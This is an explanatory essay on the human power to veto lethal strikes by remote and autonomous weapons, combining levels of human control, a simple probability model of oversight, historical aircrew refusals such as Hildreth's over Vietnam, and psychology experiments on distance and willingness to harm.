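# The Human Veto over Lethal Strikes in Remote and Autonomous Weapons

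## What a human veto is and what it needs to work

A human veto is a person's power to refuse, delay or cancel a lethal strike that other people or a machine have proposed or begun. The simplest case is a rifleman who declines to fire at someone in plain view. Air strikes are more complicated because one person may find the target, another confirm it, a third authorise the attack and a fourth fire, and perhaps none of them sees the people who will die except as shapes on a screen. This distance can weaken a veto by hiding the facts that would justify a refusal, and it may also weaken the reluctance to kill.

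### The stages of a strike

In a hypothetical case, intelligence staff believe that a white pickup truck is carrying the commander of an armed group, and an armed drone is in the area.

The strike starts with nomination, when an analyst or a piece of software puts the truck on a list of proposed targets, along with a file of phone signals and past sightings. Anyone who reviews the list can cross the truck off or ask for more evidence. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) describes a 230-page Pentagon manual on developing targets, with a warning in bold type that carelessness at this stage can do strategic damage to the United States.

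The next step is identification. The drone's pilot and its sensor operator, who runs the camera and often guides the weapon, find a white truck and have to establish that it is the right one and who is inside. Either can report that what they see does not match the file. The crew then needs approval, usually from a commander somewhere else, who can refuse or tell them to wait until the truck has left the village. Finally, the pilot releases the missile and, even with approval, can hold fire until that moment.

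Suppose a missile flies for 25 seconds. If it follows a laser spot, the sensor operator has most of that time to divert it by moving the spot into an empty field. But the crew can't stop the missile after release if it steers itself to fixed coordinates and accepts no new commands.

### Approving and vetoing

Releasing the weapon also changes what happens when nobody responds. Before release, a strike needs somebody's consent, so a commander who falls asleep or loses the radio link has in effect stopped it. Once the missile is in flight, the same lapse lets the strike go ahead, because the missile continues to its target unless somebody objects. Engineers call the first arrangement management by consent and the second management by exception. A human veto in the broad sense covers both.

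With enough automation, the reversal can come much earlier than release. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018), the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, set out for diplomats five levels of human control. At the first level, a person deliberates about a target before starting any attack. At the second, a person chooses from a list of targets that a program supplies. At the third, the program selects a target and a person must approve it. At the fourth, the program selects a target and a person has only a limited time to veto it. At the fifth, nobody is involved. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) drop the time limit from the fourth level and describe a supervisor who can override the program and abort the attack. This difference matters because a veto's value depends heavily on how long the person has to use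 it.

Sharkey rejected the fourth level because an attack that goes ahead by default undermines the legal presumptions that protect civilians. Sharkey also rejected the third level, because people who approve a machine's proposals tend towards automation bias, accepting the output even when other evidence contradicts it. An approver who consents to everything provides no protection. A consent rule is therefore safer than a veto when the operator is absent or the communications link fails, but its advantage is much less clear when the operator is present and inclined to approve.

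*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) describes an experiment in which operators supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy a set of targets. In three versions of the display, the operators armed and fired the weapons themselves. In the fourth, software did both once preset rules were satisfied. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, explain that a box appeared up to 30 seconds before each of these actions and let the operator veto it. The fourth version performed best on several measures, but it also led to more cases of drones destroying friendly targets by mistake. The experiment had only 12 participants and compared the veto with manual firing, not with approving a machine's proposal, so the result is only a hint about defaults.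 Earlier experiments that Cummings and Mitchell review found that management by consent worked better than fully manual control, while results for management by exception were mixed.

The choice of default is still unsettled. Bloomberg reported in June 2026, in a story NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, that revised US targeting doctrine describes a move from systems in which "a human initiates actions" to systems in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements could be true, because "in the loop" can refer to someone whose approval is required or to someone who can veto an action the system has initiated.

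### What the human still does

These weapons are easiest to tell apart by what is left for a person to do. The Pentagon categorizes them mainly by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, and hardly by how sophisticated the machine is, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

With a remote weapon, such as a piloted drone, a person chooses the target and controls the weapon from afar. With a decision-support system, software proposes or ranks targets and a person decides whether to attack. Militaries have used such software since the 1970s (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, *Stop Saying "AI"*, 2026). Newer versions learn from data to recognise vehicles or weapons in sensor feeds. The US defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop, *Pentagon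 updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023).

That last definition explicitly includes weapons that an operator can override, so an autonomous weapon may come with a veto. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, gives the example of a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in a set area. A commander can switch it off, but the gun still selects and engages targets by itself, and a person monitors and reacts far less well than the machine. The Turkish news outlet Anews wrote in November 2026 that the user of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when or where. Such a user can shut the weapon down or refuse to activate it without ever having had a particular strike to consider.

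One attack can involve more than one of these. For example, software may have nominated the white truck that a crew then watches through a remote weapon. US commanders insist on a distinction between AI that supports an attack and AI that controls it, according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*. That distinction is clear on paper but becomes less so in practice as the people acting on the AI's output do less checking of their own. There is also no international definition of lethal autonomous weapons, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* complained in July 2026 that people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous systems. The US wording quoted above dates from January 2023. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews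 after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

### Perceptual distance

In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for UN talks, Roff and Moyes (2016) treated it as an open question how far away, in space or time, a person can be and still be said to control a strike. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* expresses doubt that control means much when a person releases a weapon from 4,000 miles away. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, would judge human control by time, geography and discernment together. This seems a better approach, because distance alone is a poor guide to what a person can see.

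Perceptual distance is how little of the target a person can sense. It depends partly on range, which is the decisive factor for the naked eye. It also depends on speed. A pilot flying at 250 metres per second past a road that is visible for 5 kilometres has 20 seconds to look at it. Viewing time can be long at any range, so a drone crew on another continent may watch the same road for hours. Image quality limits what the crew can see, however long they watch. If each pixel covers 10 centimetres of ground, a person half a metre across is five pixels wide, which is too few to show a face.

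The remaining part is reliance on other people's descriptions. A commander who hears "four adult men" over the radio is hearing someone else's conclusion, probably without that person's doubts. The commander might be 20 miles from the truck and the drone's pilot 7,000 miles away, but the pilot would still have a more direct view of it.

Distance in this sense can reduce a crew's knowledge, so that they never learn a child is in the truck. It can also reduce their reluctance to strike, so that they know about the child but the child's presence matters less to them than it would at the roadside. The first effect is close to true by definition. The second is a psychological hypothesis that needs its own evidence, particularly since hours of watching might make a crew more reluctant. The two effects also need different remedies, because a sharper camera helps a crew that cannot see the child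 but may make no difference to a crew that can see the child and does not object.

### When a strike is wrongful

The laws of war supply the grounds for refusing a strike. Distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from fighters and to aim only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take feasible care to spare civilians, which includes calling off an attack once it is apparent that the attack would break either of the other two rules.

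All three rules depend on facts about particular people in a particular place, and some of those facts change while the missile is in the air. Lawyers judge attackers by what the attackers knew or should have known. A stricter standard is more useful for assessing a veto, because the legal one would count a crew that could see nothing as having made no mistakes. Under the stricter standard, a strike is wrongful if a fully informed person applying these rules would refuse it.

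### Four conditions for a stop

A person can stop a wrongful strike only if the evidence reaches them, they recognise what it means, they are willing to object, and their objection takes effect in time.

Research on civilian AI has produced much the same list. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) require that an overseer have causal power over the system, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide oversight into monitoring and intervention, with preconditions for each. They tried their template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, so applying it to air strikes is an extrapolation, though it fits closely.

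| Condition | How it fails in the truck strike | Nearest idea in Sterz and colleagues | Nearest idea in Gaube and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence reaches the person | The camera is on the road ahead when a child climbs in | Epistemic access | Information availability |
| The person recognises it | The child is on screen and the crew takes the shape for an adult | Epistemic access; self-control, where attention drifts | Detection and interpretation |
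| The person is willing to object | The sensor operator sees the child and keeps quiet | Fitting intentions; self-control | Oversight capability, which includes willingness |
| The objection takes effect in time | The order to abort comes when the missile can no longer turn | Causal power | Intervention feasibility; authority to act |

The condition people most easily forget is that the operator must be willing to refuse a strike. Sharkey requires operators to be aware of the target area, able to perceive changes and mentally active in the decision, with time to deliberate and a means of aborting quickly. An operator could meet all of these requirements and still go along with a strike he or she believed to be wrong.

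The last condition can also seem to be met when it is not. Sterz and colleagues describe "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work, or a setting in which others ignore the overseer's actions by default. A fast pace can have the same effect. ABC17 News reported in 2026 that Kurilla, a former head of US Central Command, had described a system that could deal with more than a thousand targets every 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Many teams work in parallel, so no single officer has to decide that fast, but an objection that takes ten minutes to go up the chain of command is slow compared with that pace.

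The chance of a stop is the product of the four. Write W for a wrongful strike, E for evidence reaching the person, R for recognition, O for an objection and T for its taking effect in time:

P(stop | W) = P(E | W) × P(R | W, E) × P(O | W, E, R) × P(T | W, E, R, O)

The vertical bar means "given", so each factor is the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier steps have succeeded. The formula holds whether or not the steps are independent, as long as a stop needs all four. It therefore leaves out lucky escapes, such as a missile that fails to explode.

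In an invented example where the factors are 0.8 for evidence, 0.7 for recognition, 0.6 for willingness and 0.9 for timing, their product is about 0.30, so about seven in ten wrongful strikes go ahead. If one factor alone falls to 0.1, the product drops to 0.038 for evidence, 0.043 for recognition, 0.050 for willingness or 0.034 for timing. Even if the other three were perfect, the product would be only 0.1, because it can never exceed its smallest factor. In practice the factors also affect one another. For example, waiting for a clearer picture improves the evidence but leaves less time for an objection to work.

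Adding reviewers who can each stop a strike helps less when they rely on the same evidence. If three reviewers each had an independent 0.30 chance of stopping a wrongful strike, together they would stop about two in three. But reviewers often look at the same video. If the decisive fact has only a 0.1 chance of appearing on it, reviewers who rely on that video alone cannot have more than a 0.1 chance of stopping the strike, however many there are.

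### Stopping a lawful strike

This formula cannot be the only measure, because a person who refused every strike would score very well on it while also blocking lawful strikes. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, the problem of telling a real signal from noise. A person gathers cues until they seem strong enough to justify stepping in. Someone who demands less evidence before objecting will stop more wrongful strikes but also block more lawful ones. Only better evidence, or better judgment of it, reduces both missed wrongful strikes and blocked lawful ones. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who trusted a system too little, or themselves too much, overrode correct outputs.

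Since most proposed strikes are presumably lawful, even a low rate of this error produces many mistaken refusals. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 proposed strikes are wrongful. A veto that stops 30 percent of the wrongful strikes prevents 15 of them. If it also stops 4 percent of the 950 lawful strikes, it blocks 38 of those. An officer who reviewed the 53 refusals would find that nearly three-quarters were mistaken, and might well conclude that the crews were too timid, even though the veto had prevented 15 wrongful attacks.

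The harm done by a mistaken refusal depends on the target. If the target is a truck that will be on the same road tomorrow, the refusal delays the strike by a day. If the truck's passengers are on their way to attack a village, villagers may die because of the delay. If the target is a missile about to hit a ship, a delay of a few seconds can kill the crew.

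## What aircrew could see, and when they held fire

During the Vietnam War, the American squadron commander James Robert Hildreth and his wingman were ordered to burn a village but dropped their napalm wide of it. Hildreth later said that he would have obeyed in a faster aircraft because he would not have seen the people. His remark is an unusually direct statement of the idea that distance weakens a veto, though the details of the case fit that idea less well.

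### The order to burn a village

Hildreth, then a lieutenant colonel in the US Air Force, arrived at Pleiku in South Vietnam in March 1967 and flew 285 combat missions in the A-1E Skyraider, a propeller-driven attack aircraft. On one of them, according to Hugh Turley's *The Wingman and the Village* (2010), he led two Skyraiders to a target on the country's northern coast. A forward air controller, who directs strikes from a small aircraft near the target, told him the target was an enemy village.

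Hildreth thought the target looked wrong. It was an old settlement of three or four hundred houses, with perhaps 1,200 to 1,500 people. He asked why it was a target, and the controller replied that three Viet Cong in black pajamas had run into it from a rice paddy. Hildreth said he wore black pajamas himself. The controller insisted that the men had carried weapons, and Hildreth suggested these might have been rakes or hoes. The controller then said that the provincial governor, a South Vietnamese lieutenant colonel, was in the back seat of his plane and had vouched for the target.

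Hildreth flew in low for a closer look and to see whether anyone would shoot at him. Instead he saw small children smiling and waving in a courtyard. The controller still wanted the village burned, and told the pilots to place the napalm so that the sea breeze would spread the fire through the whole village. They planned runs from opposite directions. The wingman dropped his napalm across the road. Hildreth saw a woman run from a hut with a baby on her back and a young child by the hand. He dropped his napalm away from the village too, and the controller was furious.

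Back at base, the wingman said he had three small grandchildren and could never have faced them again. He wanted no more combat missions, so Hildreth transferred him to another unit. Hildreth reported the incident to a brigadier general at Seventh Air Force, who answered, as Hildreth remembered it, that the village had not paid its taxes and the governor was teaching it a lesson. A few days later Hildreth flew over the same area and saw that the village was completely destroyed.

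Decades later, someone asked him whether he would have bombed it from an F-105, a supersonic fighter-bomber. He said, "Yes, [because] you don't see the people." He had flown F-105s in Europe before the war.

His doubts had started before the low pass, with the look of the place and the unconvincing story about pajamas. By his own answer, those doubts alone would not have stopped him in a jet. The waving children do not seem to have been enough either, because in Turley's account he went on to plan an attack run. He dropped wide only after he had seen the woman, and by then he may also have seen his wingman disobey, so nobody can now tell how much each influenced him.

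The veto also applied only to the two pilots' own napalm, and neither pilot could take the village off anyone's list of targets. Although all four conditions for a stop held that day, the village survived only a few more days.

### What rests on one man's memory

The Hyattsville Life & Times, a community newspaper in Maryland, published Turley's article in July 2010, more than four decades after the mission. The article drew on a recent interview in which Hildreth could not recall the name of the village or the province. Turley gave no date for the mission. It probably took place in 1967, but Hildreth's tour ran into March 1968.

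Hildreth also recorded an oral history for a project in Nash County, North Carolina. The catalogue entry on DigitalNC, a library of the state's digitized records, covers the order to drop napalm, the two pilots' disobedience, a population of 1,200 or more civilians and the unpaid taxes. He therefore told the core of the story consistently at least twice, which is reassuring about his memory but doesn't corroborate the story, because both versions come from him.

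The story has become more definite in retelling. William Astore, a retired Air Force officer writing for the Eisenhower Media Network, a group of military and foreign policy experts, quoted from an oral interview that Hildreth gave about fifteen years after retiring, which would be around 1996. Hildreth said in it that the affair had made him "really sick", and that General William Momyer, who commanded Seventh Air Force, had assured him he was "doing some good, somewhere". But Astore writes that the wingman saw the fleeing woman, while Turley writes that Hildreth did. Astore also states as fact that an official report listed the target as completely destroyed and 1,200 people as killed from the air. Turley wrote only that Hildreth was sure the report had read that way. The figure matches the low end of Hildreth's own estimate of the population, which would mean that no one escaped.

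None of these accounts names the wingman, the controller or the brigadier general. Hildreth's service is documented, but he is the only source for the conversations, the low pass and the reason for the strike. There is some reason to believe him, because a retired general trying to improve his reputation would be unlikely to volunteer that he would have burned the village if he had been flying a faster plane.

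### What height and speed allow

The F-105 answer can also be roughly checked with simple geometry. An object of height h at distance d spans an angle of about h/d radians, and a radian is about 3,438 arcminutes, or sixtieths of a degree. A person 1.7 metres tall spans about 58 arcminutes at 100 metres, nearly twice the width of the full Moon. At 5,000 metres the same person spans 1.2 arcminutes, which is close to the smallest detail normal eyesight can resolve, about 1 arcminute.

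Pilots see people more from above than from the side, which makes them even harder to make out. From directly overhead, a standing adult appears only about as wide as their shoulders.

| Distance | Adult from the side (1.7 m) | Small child from the side (1 m) | Adult from directly above (0.5 m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 58 arcminutes | 34 | 17 |
| 500 m | 12 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 m | 5.8 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
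| 5,000 m | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Speed limits how long aircrew can see what is below them. A village 500 metres long passes beneath an aircraft in 6.7 seconds at 75 metres per second, a plausible speed for a Skyraider on a slow pass, and in 2 seconds at 250 metres per second, a speed closer to a jet's. Flying lower does not help the jet pilot, because at a height of 100 metres the ground directly below moves past the jet at 143 degrees per second, too fast for the eye to follow comfortably, compared with 43 for the Skyraider.

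The difference between the two aircraft is greater when the pilot has to release a bomb. An adult about 1,170 metres away appears 5 arcminutes high, the same as the letters on the normal-vision line of an eye chart. That distance can serve as a generous limit for recognising a human figure. A bomb released in level flight at 100 metres falls for about 4.5 seconds. If air resistance is ignored, it travels forward about 340 metres from the Skyraider and 1,130 metres from the jet, so the pilots have to release it that far short of the target. The Skyraider pilot therefore has about 11 seconds between the moment a figure becomes recognisable and the moment of release, while the jet pilot has about a seventh of a second. Air resistance would shorten both distances and give the jet pilot somewhat longer, but still not long enough to notice a woman with two children and think about her.

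These figures describe a single pass, and a Skyraider could make several. In *Wings and Wrenches*, a history of another Skyraider squadron, Halliday (2010) wrote that the aircraft flew "low and slow", gave its pilot an excellent view, could absorb heavy damage and could stay up for more than six hours fully loaded. Hildreth could argue with the controller, go down for a look and come back.

The optics support Hildreth, at least on what he would have missed, but they don't fully explain his answer. He had already estimated that well over a thousand people lived in the village, and he would have known that from any aircraft. If he would still have bombed it from an F-105, then he learned more from seeing the people than that they existed, or seeing them affected him in some other way. It may have given him evidence that they were not hostile, and it may also have made him more reluctant to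 accept their deaths. His one-sentence answer is consistent with either explanation.

### Aborts from fast jets

Fast-jet crews can sometimes see enough to hold fire. In April 2017, US Navy F/A-18s near Mosul, in Iraq, had clearance to attack and were about 20 seconds from releasing their weapons when one airman thought he saw someone leave a building. He couldn't tell whether it was a soldier or a civilian, so he radioed an abort. Over the next ten minutes, the aviators watched hundreds of civilians come out of the neighbouring buildings and estimated that the strike would have reached many of them. Captain James McCall, who commanded the carrier's air wing, described the incident to reporter Hope Hodge Seck for *Navy Pilot's Gutsy Last-Second Call Saves Civilian Lives Near Mosul* (2017).

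McCall thought the bomb would have hit within about 45 seconds of its release. A freely falling object drops 4.4 kilometres in 30 seconds and almost 10 in 45, so the jets were probably several kilometres up. A person seen from that height is at most a speck to the naked eye. The airman was most likely looking at a magnified picture from a targeting camera, which would have restored much of the detail lost to height and speed.

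The airman near Mosul also acted on much less information than Hildreth, who had seen children at play and a mother running. The airman had seen one figure he could not identify, and he treated that doubt as a reason to stop. Stopping was easier for him than for Hildreth, who had a furious controller and a provincial governor on the other end of the radio. Crews had rehearsed ambiguous strikes and discussed the rules of engagement with lawyers on the way to the Gulf, a single radio call was enough to end the attack, and the airman's commander approved of his decision afterwards.

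The sighting came at most about 65 seconds before the expected impact. If the person had walked out half a minute later, the bomb would already have been in the air.

Sight played an even smaller part in a Canadian case from the 2011 NATO campaign in Libya. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Canadian fighter pilots supporting a ground attack mission aborted a proposed strike because they judged the risk to civilians too high. The ICRC does not describe the pilots seeing a particular person. It presents the abort as respect for distinction, proportionality and precautions, and suggests that military ethics and a wish to keep the Canadian public's support for the operation may have influenced the pilots. A pilot can judge such a risk from a map, the size of the bomb and the number of houses nearby.

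### Bombardiers who could not see anyone

American bomber crews in the Second World War attacked from several miles up, and from September 1943 they sometimes bombed through cloud by radar. Venable (2023), in *Living with Killing*, argues from memoirs and wartime medical reports that many were still deeply troubled by killing. This suggests that sight was not what mattered most, and it contradicts Dave Grossman's theory that distance makes killing easier.

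During the bombing run, the pilot handed temporary control of the aircraft to the bombardier, who alone chose when to release the bombs. Medical officers reported that some bombardiers were psychologically unable to drop them. One young man on his second mission blacked out over the target, and the navigator had to release the bombs for him. Venable partly attributes some of the war's worst misses, which could be miles wide, to this resistance.

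That interpretation is plausible, but the evidence for it is mixed. The medical officer who called such blackouts common listed them alongside panic in the air, attempts to bail out and bombs jettisoned over friendly territory. Men who expected to die at any moment could do all of these things without thinking about the people below. Much of Venable's other evidence concerns guilt and trauma, which show that distance did not protect crews from feeling bad afterwards, but these crews had still dropped their bombs.

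For some crew members, imagination partly made up for what they couldn't see. The night before his first mission, Bert Stiles, a B-17 co-pilot, reflected that from so high up he would never know if women or small children were in the way. The more he thought about it, the uglier it seemed. He flew his tour anyway, then chose to fly fighters to protect other bomber crews. Charles Stevens, a bombardier, was haunted by the civilians he had helped to kill. When his bombs failed to drop on his first two missions, he wondered whether he had made mistakes to avoid killing. But he was more frightened that his crew might die on a mission that achieved nothing. Refusing to bomb would have spared strangers he couldn't see but, in his view, at the expense of the friends flying with him.

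From November 1943, the Army Air Forces also had specially trained bombardiers at the front of a formation release first, and the rest followed. Most bombardiers no longer had to decide when to drop their bombs, so a man with doubts could go along with the others.

### People who saw and went ahead

The bombing of Japan is a rough test in the other direction, because crews there moved closer to their victims. The first raid on Tokyo from the Mariana Islands, on November 24, 1944, was a high-altitude attack on an aircraft factory. *Fighting with a Conscience* (Holland, 1992) recounts that a 120-knot tailwind pushed the B-29s to a ground speed of 445 miles per hour, which strained the bombsights and the men using them. Only 48 bombs fell in the factory area. General Curtis LeMay took over the campaign in January 1945 and changed the tactics after weeks of similar results.

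On the night of March 9–10, 1945, LeMay sent bombers carrying incendiaries over Tokyo at roughly 5,000 to 9,000 feet. The fires killed around 100,000 people by the usual estimate. Some airmen in the later waves could smell burning flesh from inside their aircraft, and they still dropped their bombs.

The raid is an imperfect test of how seeing victims affects aircrew, because these crews probably could not pick out individuals. From 2,000 metres an adult spans about 3 arcminutes even when seen from the side, and the crews were looking down at night through smoke. But they must have known from the smell that people were burning, and there was still no wave of refusals. They also had a reason to continue that Hildreth, with his story about three men in pajamas, lacked. Holland describes American air leaders as convinced that harsher bombing would save lives by ending the war sooner.

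A closer comparison is a flight that the British war correspondent Max Hastings made in the co-pilot's seat of a South Vietnamese Skyraider, the same slow aircraft that Hildreth flew. In his account, reproduced in Hewitt (2004), two aircraft circled near the Lao border for more than an hour without finding a target. When the pilot reported that he was low on fuel, the American spotter pointed out some huts east of a river and told him to bomb them. The pair made three passes with bombs and cannon, for no military purpose that Hastings could see. The pilots had the same kind of instruction from a spotter plane as Hildreth, but nothing in the passage suggests that anyone asked why the huts were a target, which was the first thing Hildreth had done.

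On March 16, 1968, soldiers of an American infantry company killed hundreds of unarmed villagers at My Lai, most of them women, children and old men. Distance had almost nothing to do with the killing, most of which happened at close range, often within a few feet, where the soldiers could see their victims' faces. A few soldiers refused to take part.

Hugh Thompson, who was flying a small observation helicopter overhead with two crewmen, did intervene. At first the crew saw bodies and assumed that the artillery barrage had killed them. They marked a wounded young woman with green smoke so that troops would help her. Then, hovering low and less than twenty feet away, they watched the company's captain walk up and shoot her. They had been seeing the evidence for some time, but according to the gunner, Lawrence Colburn, they realised only then that Americans were doing the killing.

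Thompson reported the killing by radio, but it continued. He landed and argued with Lieutenant William Calley, who told him to mind his own business. He then landed again between advancing soldiers and a group of villagers, and told his crew to fire on the soldiers if they tried to kill the villagers. Two gunship pilots helped him fly the group out. He angrily reported the massacre at headquarters, and the commander of the operation ordered the killing to stop, but most of the victims were already dead.

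American officers and other helicopter crewmen overhead could also see the growing piles of bodies, according to Truthout's *Kill Anything That Moves Military Doctrine Began in Vietnam*, and the military afterwards announced a victory over 128 enemy troops. These witnesses had much the same view as Thompson. Being outside the infantrymen's company and its chain of command perhaps set him apart from the infantrymen, but many of the others in the air were outside it too. He seems to have differed from those other witnesses in his character and in what he saw at close range when the captain fired.

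### Why recorded refusals mislead

Collecting stories like these makes sight look more important than it is, because some refusals are more likely to be recorded than others. The Mosul abort became a story because hundreds of civilians then walked into view. If the street had stayed empty, it would have been an ordinary cancelled strike. McCall mentioned other aborts but described none of them. He also told the story while investigators were examining other US strikes near Mosul that had allegedly killed many civilians. He had an obvious interest in showing that aviators were careful, although his own squadrons had not taken part in those strikes.

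Some refusals to strike look like bad aim. When napalm lands across the road or bombs fall in a field, the cause could be a mistake, a malfunction or a decision, and the person responsible may have good reason not to say which. The record is even less complete for strikes that went ahead, because crews that saw children and attacked have little reason to talk about it, and those that didn't see them may not know children were there.

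An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose that 200 crews are ordered to attack villages they ought to spare, and that half of them see the people on the ground. Ten of the 100 crews that see people refuse, as do two of the 100 that don't. Seeing people makes refusal five times as likely, yet 90 percent of the crews that see them still attack. Now suppose that half of the refusals after a sighting become public, because they make vivid stories, but only a tenth of the others do. The public record will contain, on average, 25 refusals with a sighting for every one without. A reader of that record would wrongly conclude that crews hardly ever refuse unless they see their victims, and might well assume, also wrongly, that crews who do see them usually refuse.

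### Whether a refusal needs sight

Aircrew can refuse a strike without seeing the people it would hit. Michael Heck, who refused to fly further B-52 missions over North Vietnam in 1972, and the Israeli pilots who refused strikes in the occupied territories in 2003 objected on principle, without a particular person in view. The Canadian pilots over Libya could weigh a risk to people they may never have seen. If Venable is right about even a few of the bombardiers, some men balked at killing people they could not see.

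It is plainly not sufficient either. My Lai settles that by itself, whatever one makes of the Tokyo crews.

Sight matters most when the crew has been given a false description of the target and has no other way to discover the error. A pilot who objects to bombing cities in general can refuse before takeoff, but one who accepts the campaign and believes the briefing needs evidence that the briefing is wrong. Hildreth saw a courtyard of waving children and then a woman running with two more. A camera image can also provide such evidence, as it probably did near Mosul, and so could a truthful answer on the radio about the taxes.

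The cases therefore support a modest version of Hildreth's claim. Seeing people can give aircrew the fact that justifies a refusal, and it may also make them more reluctant to kill, but the stories can't show how much each contributes. Hildreth learned the fact and felt the reluctance within the same few seconds over the village.

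## Experiments on distance and the willingness to harm

Hildreth's story does not separate knowledge from reluctance, but experimenters can do so by giving all participants the same facts about a victim and varying only the victim's distance. Psychologists have tried this with electric shocks, insects and money. Most found that distance makes people somewhat readier to do harm, though the effects are smaller and less certain than the best-known theory of killing suggests.

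### Grossman's theory and Marshall's numbers

That theory comes from Dave Grossman, a retired US Army officer who taught psychology at West Point. In *On Killing* (1995), he argued that people have a deep resistance to killing other people, and that it weakens as the victim gets further away. On this view, killing with a bayonet is so hard that it almost never happens, while bomber crews kill fairly easily. As Venable explains, Grossman multiplied distance by four other factors: the demands of authority, the sharing of guilt within a group, the victim's attractiveness as a target and the killer's aggressiveness. None of these four has a unit of measurement, so no one can use the formula to predict how much difference an extra mile would make.

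Grossman's case for a deep resistance to killing relied on S. L. A. Marshall, a US Army historian who reported after the Second World War that only about one in five American infantrymen had fired their weapons in combat. Marshall said the figure came from group interviews with infantry companies soon after combat. In 1988 the historian Roger Spiller pointed out that Marshall's surviving notebooks contain no tallies of who fired, and that an officer who usually sat in on the interviews could not recall Marshall asking who had.

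Marshall's firing rate, even if accurate, would be weak evidence about the effect of distance, because he did not compare soldiers at different ranges. Soldiers may also hold fire because they see no enemy or fear giving away their position. Grossman's evidence from air combat is no stronger. Aces made up about 1 percent of fighter pilots and reportedly scored 30 to 40 percent of the kills, from which Grossman inferred that the other pilots were reluctant to kill. Differences in skill and opportunity could easily produce the same pattern.

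Venable thinks Marshall was broadly right that people resist killing and that armies have to train them out of it. This is plausible even without Marshall's numbers. But the resistance could fail to weaken with distance, and testing whether it does weaken requires comparing near and far victims.

### Milgram's four distances

Stanley Milgram made the most famous comparison of people's willingness to harm at different distances, at Yale in 1961 and 1962. A volunteer, the "teacher", gave a "learner" a stronger electric shock for each wrong answer, while an experimenter told him to continue. The shocks were fake and the learner was an actor. Milgram counted how many volunteers continued to 450 volts. In *Meta-Milgram* (2014), Haslam, Loughnan and Perry checked the counts for every version of the experiment against his handwritten records.

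When the learner sat in the next room and did not cry out, 26 of 40 men (65 percent) gave the strongest shock. When the men could hear him scream, 25 of 40 did (62.5 percent). The number fell to 16 (40 percent) when the learner was in the same room, and to 12 (30 percent) when the men had to hold his hand on the shock plate.

Adding the screams therefore made almost no difference. Complete silence may have made one, because Scientific American describes a pilot experiment with no feedback from the learner in which almost every teacher went to 450 volts. Obedience dropped most when the learner moved into the room. The size of that drop is very uncertain because each version had only 40 men. Its 95 percent confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 1 to 44 percentage points. The further drop with touch could be due to chance. The downward trend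 across all four versions is more certain, and it remained when Haslam and colleagues statistically controlled for the other things Milgram had varied.

Some other conditions affected obedience more than the learner's distance did. When another person worked the shock switch and the volunteer only read out the questions, 37 of 40 volunteers continued to the end. When two fellow teachers refused first, only 4 of 40 did. Obedience rose with distance from the learner, but it fell when the experimenter left the room and the volunteer had to continue alone, with 9 of 40 going on to the end.

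Several of these influences favoured refusal in Hildreth's case. He was close to the villagers, the controller was speaking by radio from another aircraft, and his wingman had already dropped napalm across the road. The controller's distance and the wingman's example could have made it easier for him to refuse, whatever he saw in the village.

Milgram ran his versions one after another, so the groups may have differed in other ways. His experimenter often departed from the script, and many volunteers doubted the set-up. Dariusz Dolinski and Tomasz Grzyb, psychologists at SWPS University in Poland, dealt with the first problem by randomly assigning 160 people to four seating arrangements. Medical Xpress' *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* (2024) describes their experiment, which they stopped at the tenth switch, marked 150 volts, for ethical reasons.

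With the learner in the room, 57 of 80 people pressed all ten switches, compared with 70 of 80 when the learner was elsewhere. More people obeyed fully with the experimenter beside them (69 of 80) than without (59 of 80). Obedience was highest when the experimenter was in the room and the learner was not, and a drone crew is in much the same position when a supervisor is beside them and the target is on another continent.

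This is better evidence than Milgram's that being near the victim makes people more likely to refuse. But the effect is limited, since seven in ten people did everything the experimenter asked with the victim sitting in the same room.

### The ladybug machine

In the earlier experiments, someone gave orders. Abraham Rutchick and colleagues at California State University, Northridge, tested whether distance affects killing when people can choose how much to kill. According to CSUN Today's *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (2017), they recruited more than 330 students to test a machine that supposedly ground up ladybugs to make dye or biological samples. Rutchick chose ladybugs "because everyone likes ladybugs". The students used a remote control to move the insects along a conveyor belt into a box with a grinder. The machine was fake and harmed no ladybugs.

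One group sat in the same room as the machine. A second operated it over Skype and believed it was elsewhere in California, and a third believed it was in Virginia. Each student had to kill at least two of ten ladybugs and could kill more. Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* gives slightly different details, with 317 participants and a second group who believed the machine was in the same building.

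Both accounts report that students who worked remotely killed more ladybugs than those in the room, but that it made no significant difference whether they thought the machine was nearby or across the country. This surprised Rutchick. It suggests that the screen, or not being in the room, mattered more than the number of miles, and it is a good reason to measure distance by what a person can sense.

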